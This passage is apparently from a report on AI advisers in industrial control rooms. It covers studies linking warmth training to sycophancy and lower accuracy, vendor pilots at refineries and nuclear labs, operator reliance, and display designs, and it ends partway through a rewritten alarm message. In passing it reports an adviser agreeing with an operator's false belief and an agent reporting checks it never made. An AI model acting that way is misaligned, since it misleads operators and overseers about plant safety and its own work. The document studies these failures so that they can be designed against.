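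Warm replies were shorter on average, but controlling for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A company that ran only those tests could therefore miss the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three of the original models to be warm, instead of training them to be. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did with training, but it still dropped by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief. This matters for plants because a vendor can add such an instruction in minutes.

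### Is warmth really to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the chatbot's original replies and once with warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, training on the original replies reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points on common misconceptions, 7 on trivia and 5 on medicine. Training on the warm rewrites reduced it by 6, 7 and 5 points. On this evidence, accuracy fell because the training conversations were unlike the test questions, and the warm tone had almost no additional effect.

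The two findings may both be right. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas the cold-training comparison used much larger ones. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any extra training, which would hide the effect of tone. The controls also differed. One used the original chatbot replies and the other used cold rewrites by GPT-4o, and the original replies may have been worse training material.

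Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. Training the models on examples closer to the test questions removed most of the accuracy losses, but warm training still lowered scores on a test of honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Using a firm tone to correct users and a warm one for emotional support gave better honesty scores than using a warm tone throughout.

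In their experiments with instructions alone, damage from training could not explain a drop in accuracy. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm reduced its trivia score from 73% to 62%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and could have penalised chatty answers that contained the right fact. Telling it to be warm only about emotional matters avoided the loss. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to be warm had erratic effects, raising its mathematics score from 39% to 65% but lowering its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

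These findings may not apply to newer models. The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained all date from 2024, and neither team tested the reasoning models that Alhazmi used. Tone might affect a model's answers less if the model works through the evidence before replying, but nobody has shown this for warmth training.

Choosing a fault from a list of twelve is more like the standard tests, on which warmth training did little harm, than like an open conversation. An adviser that could only choose from such a list might therefore lose less accuracy than one that chatted freely about the plant. However, GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 84.6% as Shi and colleagues made its instructions warmer, so warmth can reduce accuracy on technical subjects too. In plant diagnosis, the loss could be close to zero or several percentage points, and only a test on plant faults would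 show which.

### "I think the level sensor has failed"

In the filling-tower example, the adviser made the wrong diagnosis, but the operator could also make it. An operator who sees the level climbing and remembers that transmitters often fail might type "I think the level sensor has failed." That message has the same form as the false beliefs in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests. A sycophantic adviser would agree, and the operator would mistake its reply for a second opinion.

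The loss of information can be worked out. Suppose the operator thinks a failed sensor and an overfilling tower are equally likely. Asked a neutral question, the adviser blames the sensor in 80% of real sensor failures and 20% of overfillings. If it blames the sensor, the chance of overfilling is 20%. Now suppose the operator's remark raises those two rates to 90% and 40%. The chance of overfilling after the same reply is:

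0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 31%

If the adviser agreed every time, the chance would be 50%, and the operator would learn nothing by asking. An operator who did not know about the effect would assume 20% in every case. Under the 30% threshold from the earlier alarm-flood example, a 31% chance warrants a phone call to the field, but this operator would not make it.

Agreeing with an operator is not always sycophancy, because the operator may well be right. An operator who has watched a gauge stick fourteen times, as one did at Buncefield, knows something that the adviser may not, and the adviser should take that into account. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training a model not to be sycophantic can make it worse at revising its answers when it should. An adviser that rejected every suggestion of a sensor fault would cause needless shutdowns, and operators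 would soon ignore it.

The operator's mood might also affect the model's answer, but the evidence conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth reduced accuracy more when users expressed sadness. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, the models became slightly less sycophantic. However, accuracy on medical reasoning fell in most cases, and one model sometimes responded with crisis-support resources instead of an answer. Such a reply would waste a frightened operator's time during an alarm flood.

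### More errors, accepted more often

Warmth could make an adviser wrong more often and make operators more likely to believe it, and the two effects multiply. Suppose a plain adviser is wrong in 10% of consultations and operators accept 50% of its wrong advice, while a warm version is wrong in 20% and operators accept 67% of its wrong advice. The rise in acceptance from 50% to 67% is roughly what the experiment on warm chatbots implies. Operators would then accept wrong advice in 5% of consultations with the plain adviser and about 13% with the warm one.

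| Adviser | Advice that is wrong | Wrong advice accepted | Accepted errors per 1,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Less accurate, no more persuasive | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| More persuasive, equally accurate | 10% | 67% | 67 |
| Both | 20% | 67% | 134 |

Accepted errors rise from 5% to about 13% of consultations. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the inputs come from different tasks. The acceptance figures are from members of the public answering quiz questions, and the assumed 10-percentage-point increase in errors is loosely based on models answering trivia and medical questions. That increase is also larger than the average Ibrahim and colleagues found for plain questions, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the true increase could be much smaller.

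The loss of accuracy also removes the main advantage of a persuasive adviser, which is that people accept more of its good advice. If operators accepted 80% of correct advice from the plain version and 89% from the warm one, they would accept correct advice 720 times per 1,000 consultations with the plain version and 712 times with the warm one. They would also accept 84 more errors from the warm version.

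The calculation uses the same acceptance rate for every wrong answer. Operators are probably more likely to accept sycophantic errors, because these repeat what the operator already thinks. If all 100 additional errors were sycophantic and operators accepted 90 of them, the number of accepted errors would rise from 134 to 157.

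## Reports from plants that use AI advisers

Plant records could replace the assumed figures in this calculation if they showed how often an adviser was wrong and how often operators followed its wrong advice. By late 2026, refineries and chemical works were using or testing several advisers, and nuclear laboratories had built others. Most of the published information comes from sellers and their customers, who describe successes in far more detail than errors.

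### Forecasts at a Texas refinery

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant runs on the company's distributed control system and warns operators of alarms before they sound. Honeywell (2026) began selling it in March after pilots with Chevron, TotalEnergies and others, in which it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. It uses language models to analyse a site's data and "proactively advise operators of impending issues".

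The most detailed account comes from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where the pilot covers a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products. If steam pressure dips there, a compressor can trip, and the operator has little time to decide which equipment can do without steam. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports a talk by Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the site. The pilot began in October 2024 and has had four uses:

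| Use | What the operator receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steam disturbances | Warning of a coming pressure dip | 10 to 18 minutes' more notice; operators acted on at least two alerts |
| Coke drum cycles | Drum status, "out-of-sync" warnings, alerts to delay decoking | 75% accuracy; dropped |
| Heater cleaning | Early signs of coke build-up, advice on timing | About 75% accuracy; judged promising |
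| Alarm guidance | Responses that worked in past events | Covers more than 300 instrument tags; still under evaluation |

Two of the models had about the same accuracy, but the refinery dropped only one. Switching between drums also depends on conditions that the drum model did not cover. The heater is cleaned every 28 to 30 days and its model updates its forecast every two hours, so staff have plenty of time to notice a bad forecast.

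The steam warnings leave less time, but ten extra minutes is enough to phone a field operator. Early warning can therefore make checking easier. However, a forecast is harder to check than a diagnosis, because the pressure may still look normal when the alert appears.

The published lead times do not agree. Honeywell (2025) reported that the Port Arthur pilot forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes ahead. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, an article from Honeywell, gives "up to 10 minutes" for the same refinery. A maximum of 10 minutes is inconsistent with an average of 12, though the figures may come from different periods or model versions. Klein's 10 to 18 minutes is a gain over earlier warnings, so it may not be the same measure.

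Klein said that the two alerts operators acted on had validated the tool's usefulness in real time. The operators' responses show that they were willing to use the tool, but not necessarily that the alerts were right. If an operator cuts steam to minor equipment and the pressure then holds, the cut may have prevented a dip, or the alert may have been a false alarm. No one can tell which without checking whether the pressure had begun to fall before the operator acted.

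### Advice that a person approves first

Chevron has worked with Honeywell on similar alarm guidance. Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* describes how the company analysed years of alarms, operators' responses and outcomes to find the best response to each alarm. Machine learning alone produced "a lot of hallucinations", according to Chevron's Amit Jain, because it could not distinguish operators' responses to an alarm from their responses to something elsewhere in the plant. The developers added a knowledge graph, which maps how the equipment, controls and safety procedures are connected. A person now approves each recommendation before it appears on the operator's usual console.

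This procedure removes some of the risks of a chat-based adviser. The operator cannot type "I think the level sensor has failed" and get a sycophantic reply, and the approver can remove a misleading "certainly". But the approver reviews the advice before the alarm sounds, so they cannot know the state of the plant when it does. A response that worked for most past high-level alarms could still be wrong for a tower whose outlet valve is shut. Operators may also question the advice less if they know that an expert approved it.

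### Ranked options and typed questions

Other advisers help operators run a plant more profitably. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses a system called COMPAS at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Its developers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models on the results. Within seconds, a dashboard shows the operator a recommended way to run the plant efficiently, and the operator decides whether to use it. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam consumption per unit of product had fallen by about 6% in the first applications. Operators presumably followed at least some of the advice, but how much they rejected, and whether they were right to, cannot be determined from the saving.

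AspenTech's AVA answers typed questions about advanced process control, software that adjusts several parts of a plant together to keep it near its most profitable operating point. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes a demonstration in which a user asks about a crude oil unit running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA simulates changes to each variable and ranks the results by how close they come to the target. AspenTech's Heiko Claussen said that a language model asked to explain a controller by itself would make something up, so AVA takes its answers from simulations.

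A ranked list at least shows the operator alternatives, unlike the message "Continue the feed". However, every option on AVA's list is a way to reach the target. If the feed rate is low because an instrument has begun to plug, the operator may need to investigate before making any of the changes. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, similarly warned against making a change "blindly" to improve a software application's performance.

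The Ovation Virtual Advisor, from the control-system maker Emerson, also answers questions in ordinary language. According to Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026), it draws on manuals and system history and shows its evidence so that users can check the answer. It also reports anomalies, but Emerson's examples, such as a full hard disk, concern the control system's own computers and not the process. Honeywell has a separate chat assistant that helps operators and production managers automate tasks and troubleshoot problems, according to Digital Refining's *Honeywell unveils innovative AI assistant for industrial operators* (2025). Engineers, plant managers and business leaders can also ask it questions in ordinary language.

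The product closest to having a persona comes from ControlRooms, a company in Austin, Texas. Its press release on Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, calls the part that gives advice an "operations sidekick". Operators can record observations by voice, and the software drafts a summary for the next shift. If an operator accepted a wrong diagnosis and logged it, the summary could pass it on to someone who had never seen the original readings. The company says it is live at more than 30 plants, but it gave this number on the day it launched the new system, so most of those plants were probably using earlier products.

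"Sidekick" is a marketing term and does not show whether the software greets or praises operators. Sellers rarely publish complete messages. The wording they do show is functional, and none of it resembles the warm message about the tower. Warmth may therefore be uncommon in control rooms so far, although a change of model or instructions could easily make a chat-based product warm.

Claims of expertise are easier to find. Honeywell (2026) says a newer product, Experion Cognition, helps less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to "that of a seasoned veteran". Honeywell is addressing buyers, but managers could repeat the claim when they train operators. In Spain and Bliss's experiment, an expert label mattered most when people had little evidence of their own, and new operators are often in that position.

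### Nuclear tools that explain faults

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, built the diagnostic tool PRO-AID, whose results a language model can explain. As *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) describes it, PRO-AID uses equations that sensor readings should satisfy if everything is working. The amount by which an equation fails to balance is called a residual, and a residual other than zero is a symptom of a fault. A simplified version for the filling tower would be:

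residual = feed − outlet − rate at which liquid is collecting

Suppose the feed is 60 cubic metres an hour, the outlet flow is zero, and the level reading is rising at a rate equivalent to 60 cubic metres an hour. The residual is 60 − 0 − 60 = 0. The three readings are consistent, so there is no sign that the transmitter is faulty. If the outlet meter instead showed 60, with the other readings unchanged, the residual would be −60, and at least one instrument would probably be wrong. PRO-AID combines many such equations to identify which faults could explain the pattern of residuals.

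Argonne National Laboratory says that PRO-AID ranks possible faults by probability. Another program limits what the language model can say about them, and operators can ask the model follow-up questions. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that the combined system diagnosed a faulty sensor at an Argonne test facility for sodium-cooled reactor components and explained the problem to operators. One diagnosed sensor fault is very little evidence that the system is reliable. The explanation could also mislead operators when the ranking is sound. If PRO-AID gave a faulty sensor a 55% probability and a leak 40%, a fluent explanation of the sensor fault alone would omit the possible leak, which is the operator's best reason to check.

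Idaho National Laboratory's VIPER displays equipment data, work orders and condition reports to help staff predict when equipment will need maintenance. Yamani and colleagues propose their colour-coded chat interface to let operators unfamiliar with machine learning question it. They warn that a wrong answer may lead users to wrong conclusions if they miss the error, or reduce their trust in the system if they notice it.

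Some researchers give the language model a broader role. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an experimental rig with three fluid loops and gives a sample question asking GPT-4o to "advise if it is safe to increase reactor power". The software adds current readings to the question before sending it to the model. An operator can check an explanation of a sensor fault against a few instruments, but the answer "yes, it is safe" depends on many conditions that a short reply might not list.

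### The missing numbers

An operator cannot work out from an accuracy of 75% or even 95% how many alerts will be false. Suppose a model forecasts steam pressure every ten minutes, or 1,008 times a week, and a dip follows eight of those forecasts. A model that never gave a warning would be 99% accurate. A model that is right 95% of the time, whether or not a dip is coming, would catch about eight dips and raise 50 false alerts, so only about one alert in eight would be real.

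None of the Port Arthur accounts gives a false-alarm rate, the number of dips the model missed or the total number of alerts. Klein said accuracy had "increased by 85%", which could mean it rose to 85% or nearly doubled. Acting on two alerts would be an excellent record if there were only two, but a poor one if there were sixty and most were right.

False alerts from an adviser would also add to the nuisance alarms that some plants already have. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes a project to remove such alarms at one refinery. Operators who have learned to ignore nuisance alarms may also ignore an adviser's warnings.

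The accounts also omit how often operators accepted wrong advice. Few include results from after the pilot ended, when operators have grown used to the system and the engineers who set it up have left. Failed pilots get less publicity, although the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Checking In on the AI Revolution* (2026) notes that many AI pilots fail.

Plants could collect some of the missing data with little extra work. The refining magazine PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes controllers that only give recommendations at first, so that operators can compare the advice with their own judgement before the software takes over. A log of each recommendation, the operator's response and the cause eventually found would show both kinds of error.

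Child-welfare services have produced a record of this kind. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline staff who used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Experienced people can therefore calibrate their deference to some extent at work, although these staff faced no alarm floods.

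### Do operators ignore good advice more often?

Many people in the industry worry more about operators rejecting software than about operators trusting it too much. Ashcraft told Chemical Processing that an operator who sees something he cannot explain is "obligated to turn it off". *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, describes operators disabling advanced process control that they do not understand or trust. Imubit, which sells AI controllers, says the value its product delivers depends on trust, because operators can switch it off. Speakers from oil companies and Honeywell agreed at a 2025 panel that scepticism about AI is especially strong in process control, according to Control Global's *Preparing for AI is a matter of trust*.

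*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, cites one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and others in which judges often overrode the advice. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) notes that the use of AI tools lags behind their development in several fields. If plant operators also disregard AI advice, a friendlier adviser might help by persuading them to consider it.

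However, rejecting advice is underreliance only if the advice was right. Some of the judges in the review made better decisions than the algorithm, so following it more often would have made their decisions worse. Switching off a controller that moves valves is also different from ignoring a message. Dow has not given AVA to its operators, mainly because its cost is high for the value it delivers, so Dow's decision is weak evidence of how operators would respond to its advice.

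Sellers also have a commercial reason to blame low use on a lack of trust, since the other explanation is that the advice isn't very useful. The evidence from operators is thin. In the closest recent survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), maritime professionals valued the support of a collision-avoidance assistant but worried about its reliability, overreliance and the loss of expertise. Their answers describe attitudes to an assistant in test scenarios, and people who fear overreliance may still be prone to it.

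Both problems can exist in the same control room. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Chemical Processing that an operator had said to him that advanced process control software "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". He described two other operators who used it on the same type of unit. When a belt broke on a cooling fan, one foresaw that the software would cut the feed, adjusted the software to hold the rate steady and restored normal operation within 20 minutes. The other could not explain why her feed had been cut, except that the software had done it.

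An average acceptance rate would hide this difference. Klein found the alarm guidance most valuable for new operators, and Ashcraft expects AI advisers to help less experienced staff most. But inexperienced staff are also the least able to recognise a wrong diagnosis. Making the adviser more persuasive to win over sceptical veterans would also make it more persuasive to inexperienced staff.

Operators may well ignore correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice, but accepting wrong advice does more harm. An operator who ignores a correct steam forecast still has the ordinary alarm and is no worse off than before the plant bought the adviser, whereas one who believes a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the real fault. This is true only while the plant keeps enough staff to manage without the adviser. Honeywell has demonstrated Experion Cognition, which can act as well as recommend,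 at a Borouge petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi, and says it could increase "the operator's scope of responsibilities". An operator with more equipment to watch would have less time to check the software's advice and would lose more by ignoring it.

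## Design measures that help operators judge advice

A more persuasive adviser would sway both sceptical and credulous operators, so a plant needs measures that help both groups tell right advice from wrong. Researchers have tried training users on failures, giving them extra information, making them think about the advice and adapting displays to each user. Some of these measures worked, some had no clear effect and a few made decisions worse.

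### Training with deliberate failures

Simulator training can let operators see an aid fail before they encounter a failure in the plant. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this kind of training. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, people who had experienced failures in training were less complacent with the aid afterwards.

The type of failure matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 engineering students on the simulated life-support system. They warned them all that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during practice, when it missed two of the ten faults. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed another.

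| Measure | Warned only | Also practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice with missed faults made the students watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, but it did not help them reject a wrong diagnosis. According to Bahner and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. A refinery should therefore rehearse both failures, one where a tower is filling and the aid gives no message, and one where the aid wrongly diagnoses a faulty transmitter.

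By the second missed fault, the two groups did about equally well, probably because the untrained students had learned the same lesson from the first one. In a plant, though, the first missed fault could overfill the tower.

The clearest estimate of the benefit for wrong diagnoses comes from Reichenbach and colleagues, who found that 5% of students who had already seen the aid fail once followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of those who had not. Only eleven students made this error, and a standard correction for small samples would leave the difference just short of statistical significance. Students who had seen a failure checked more, but took about as long as the others to accept or reject a diagnosis. Among those who had seen a failure, none of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis when it came after five correct ones, and two of 22 did when it came after twenty. These numbers are too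 small to show that the effect fades, but a plant might reasonably repeat the exercise every few months.

These findings conflict only partly with a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, whose abstract says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even among experts. Failure training reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Instructions alone also did poorly in these experiments, since students made errors even though all of them had been warned.

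Seeing failures may also make people use a good tool less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

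If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates people had just seen, a chance to use it would have been worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. People therefore bid too little for the good tool and reacted only weakly to the extra errors, although they may also have doubted their own ability to write the instructions. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Instructors who stage a failure should probably explain afterwards which readings revealed it, so that operators learn when to doubt the adviser instead of just trusting it less.

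### Readings for and against the advice

Designers often try to prevent overreliance by having the adviser explain its recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews evidence that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong recommendations too. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, lists two common kinds of explanation as having no effect, those that show similar past cases and those that show which inputs influenced the model most.

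By this standard, "the level trace resembles earlier transmitter failures" is a poor explanation, because the operator would have to find those failures to check it. "Feed 60, outlet 0" is a good one, because the operator can check it on two meters. The list of readings can be short. Manzey and colleagues note that two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses in the life-support simulation, though the most complex faults also required a control action.

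An AI adviser should display the readings that contradict its diagnosis as well as those that support it, and state the conflict in words. In the life-support experiment, some of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened the reading that contradicted it and remembered that reading as normal. A message such as "60 cubic metres an hour unaccounted for" is harder to overlook or misread than "Outlet 0".

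The language model that made the diagnosis should not also choose the readings. A model that has wrongly blamed the transmitter may overlook the outlet meter, and one of the Korean reactor agents reported checks it had never made. Ordinary software can calculate the material balance and display the result whatever the model concludes. This recommendation is based on engineering judgement, not on an experiment with operators.

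### The operator's own diagnosis first

A diagnosis-first procedure hides the adviser's answer until the operator has entered their own diagnosis. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they can go on, so that they don't accept advice automatically. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also rates its influence as positive.

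However, *AI Watchdog* also cites a case from professional work in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing measures did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The measures were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

People who answer a question before seeing an AI's suggestion still often abandon their answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). They followed bad advice about as often as good advice. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it did not measure whether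 answering first helped.

A diagnosis-first procedure is a greater burden when the workload is high. If typing or selecting a diagnosis takes 20 seconds, an operator who does it once an hour will hardly notice. During an alarm flood with ten pieces of advice in ten minutes, entering diagnoses would take a third of the operator's time. The procedure also risks underreliance, because an operator who has recorded a wrong diagnosis may defend it against correct advice.

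A plant could limit the procedure to advice to disregard an alarm or keep the plant running, since wrongly accepting such advice does the most harm. The software should also hide the operator's answer from the language model until the model has finished its own diagnosis. Otherwise, an answer such as "I think the level sensor has failed" could produce the sycophantic agreement described earlier.

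### Advisers that ask questions

Before recommending anything, an adviser could ask, "Does the outlet flow match the feed?" To answer, the operator would have to look at the reading that shows the tower is filling, but would not have to diagnose the whole problem.

Chen and colleagues tested a related idea by giving one group of 18 people AI-generated questions that prompted them to reflect on a suggestion they had already seen. The questions placed the highest information load on users of the six aids tested and did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.30). Displaying confidence levels imposed less than a third of that load and did improve accuracy (p = 0.004). With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the questions. The paper is also a poor guide to explanations, because text explanations improved decisions according to the abstract, but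 the results section contains contradictory figures for them.

Questions about a specific reading may work better than asking operators to reflect in general terms, because they take less effort and have a definite answer. But an operator who must answer several questions to get help with a simple fault will soon click through them without looking. A sensible limit is one question about the reading most likely to show that the adviser is wrong. The software could read the outlet meter itself, so the only reason to ask is to make the operator notice the value.

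### Displays that adapt to trust

A user may need encouragement to consider advice at one moment and a reason to doubt it at another. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a display that changes with the user's trust. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

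The doctors' trust in the AI affected how well they judged its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive display gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5 and reasons against it when trust was above 8. Across the experiments, the supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% at low trust, and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% at high trust. A test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group had similar results:

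| Measure | Fixed display | Adaptive display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Right final decisions when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

These figures cover only the questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed. They also show the limits of a diagnosis-first procedure. All participants gave their own answer first, yet those with the fixed display accepted more than half of the wrong advice when their trust was high.

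Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept the advice also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing the message "the AI is thinking" for ten seconds did not reduce underreliance. The message gave people no evidence about the answer, so there was little reason to expect it to improve their judgement.

Showing the reasons every time worked less well. Always showing supporting reasons lowered the doctors' accuracy. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw opposing reasons than if they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine the reasons less closely when they always appear.

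This is a reason not to put a permanent "evidence against" line on a plant display, though perhaps not a decisive one. In the main experiments, GPT-4o could write the opposing reasons whether an answer was right or wrong. A mismatch between feed and outlet appears only when the flows differ, so operators have more reason to keep looking at it.

Adapting to operators' trust would be difficult in a control room. Operators would have to rate their trust after each decision, and they seldom learn the right answer as quickly as these participants did. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and no method identified moments of high or low trust well. Two operators at a shift handover might also see different messages about the same fault. Adapting the display to the danger would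 be simpler, for example by adding a ten-second pause only before the operator can dismiss a high-level alarm. The pause should delay only the button that accepts the advice, so that the operator can still use the controls.

### Saying where the model is weak

Vendors can tell users about a model's limits before they start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 British adults different introductions to an AI that judges photographs of skin lesions. One introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer, even though the lesion was the same. Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions and could earn a bonus for accurately estimating the predictions' quality.

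The warning had small and inconsistent effects. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how closely people's trust in the predictions matched the AI's performance, while the set of cases people saw explained about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with particular cases matters more than advance information. But part of the difference comes from the measure. The AI's accuracy differed between sets, so someone who rated their trust at 70 for every prediction would have appeared well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another.

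Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants did not learn which predictions were right. The study measured participants' ratings, not whether they followed or rejected advice.

A general warning given during installation is therefore unlikely to help much on a night shift six months later. A specific warning shown with the relevant advice, such as "Not tested on start-ups with the outlet closed", would be more useful. The software would have to detect when the warning applies, which is easier for a closed valve than for a fault its developers did not anticipate.

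Alternatively, the adviser could withhold advice where it is weak. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of financial decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. People who considered themselves expert were more likely to accept advice when the AI gave it selectively, while the others tended to be less likely to accept it. The self-rated experts apparently found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's recommendations with their own judgement.

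That could make veterans more willing to consider an adviser, while new operators might lose confidence in it. But Wolczynski and colleagues gave only sound advice and withheld it at random, so their experiment does not show whether the experts would also have accepted more wrong advice. Silence is also dangerous in a control room, because operators can take it as reassurance, as they did at Texas City and Buncefield. An adviser that cannot diagnose a fault should display "No diagnosis: readings conflict", so that operators don't assume the plant is running normally.

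### Plain or polite?

Designers can keep an adviser's courteous timing, because it leaves operators more attention for checking advice. They can leave out expressions of affection, which do not help operators check it.

Dorneich and colleagues' volunteers knew little about the messages their system had held back. Software that delays messages to avoid interrupting operators should therefore show on screen how many are waiting, and it should never hold back a reading that contradicts advice already on display.

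An adviser that thanks operators for accepting a recommendation but says nothing when they reject one rewards agreement. Showing a neutral "Recorded" after either decision avoids this.

One argument for a plain register is that it takes less time to read. At four words a second, the plain message about the tower takes about 4 seconds, the polite one 5.5 and the warm one nearly 9. The extra time hardly matters on a quiet shift, but at Milford Haven two more alarms would have arrived while the operator was reading the greeting. Plain wording also avoids polite hedges such as "it might be worth considering", which leave the strength of the evidence unclear. Evidence that people agreed more often with warm chatbots, whether the chatbots were right or wrong, also favours leaving affection out.

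One argument for politeness is that it may keep operators from ignoring good advice. Some experienced operators may dismiss a bare "Continue the feed" just because it is an order from a machine with no authority over them. Including "please" adds only a quarter of a second of reading time. Politeness may matter most when the adviser contradicts the operator, because someone who feels insulted is less likely to read the evidence. Students in one experiment also accepted fewer wrong answers from a polite chatbot, though its wording may have hinted at doubt.

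On balance, plain wording with considerate timing seems the better default. A plant whose operators prefer a "please" can add one with little downside, as long as the diagnosis stays just as direct. This is a judgement, because the experiments on tone used quizzes and games rather than control-room tasks.

### Rewriting the message about the tower

The original message was "The high level reading probably comes from a faulty transmitter. Continue the feed at its present rate." It gives a conclusion and an instruction but no reading the operator could check. The rewrite below assumes that the adviser makes the same wrong diagnosis.

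The advice begins with the observations that the level is high and rising, the feed is 60 cubic metres an hour, and the outlet flow is zero. It gives the diagnosis on a separate line, labelled as a likely cause, so that the operator can accept it without also accepting an instruction. The next line gives the evidence against the diagnosis, which is the missing liquid and the rising pressure at the base. The advice then names the check that would show whether the diagnosis is right, which is to have a field operator look at the gauge on the side of the tower.

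The deadline calculation must not depend on the suspect transmitter. Suppose the tower holds 110 cubic metres below the vapour pipe and was empty when the feed started at 01:00. By 02:10, 70 cubic metres have gone in. If none has come out, the remaining 40 cubic metres will fill in 40 minutes at the present rate, and the liquid will reach the pipe at 02:50. With a 20-minute margin for error, the feed should stop at 02:30. A field operator who needs ten minutes to reach the gauge must leave by 02:20.

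| Line on the screen | Text | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 02:10. Level high and rising. Feed 60 m³/h, outlet 0. | Experiments: explanations help when they are easy to check |
| Likely cause | Faulty level transmitter. | Experiments, with mixed results: wrong advice did more harm when it included an action |
| Against | 60 m³/h unaccounted for. Base pressure rising. | Experiments with quizzes and doctors; use of plant readings is a judgement |
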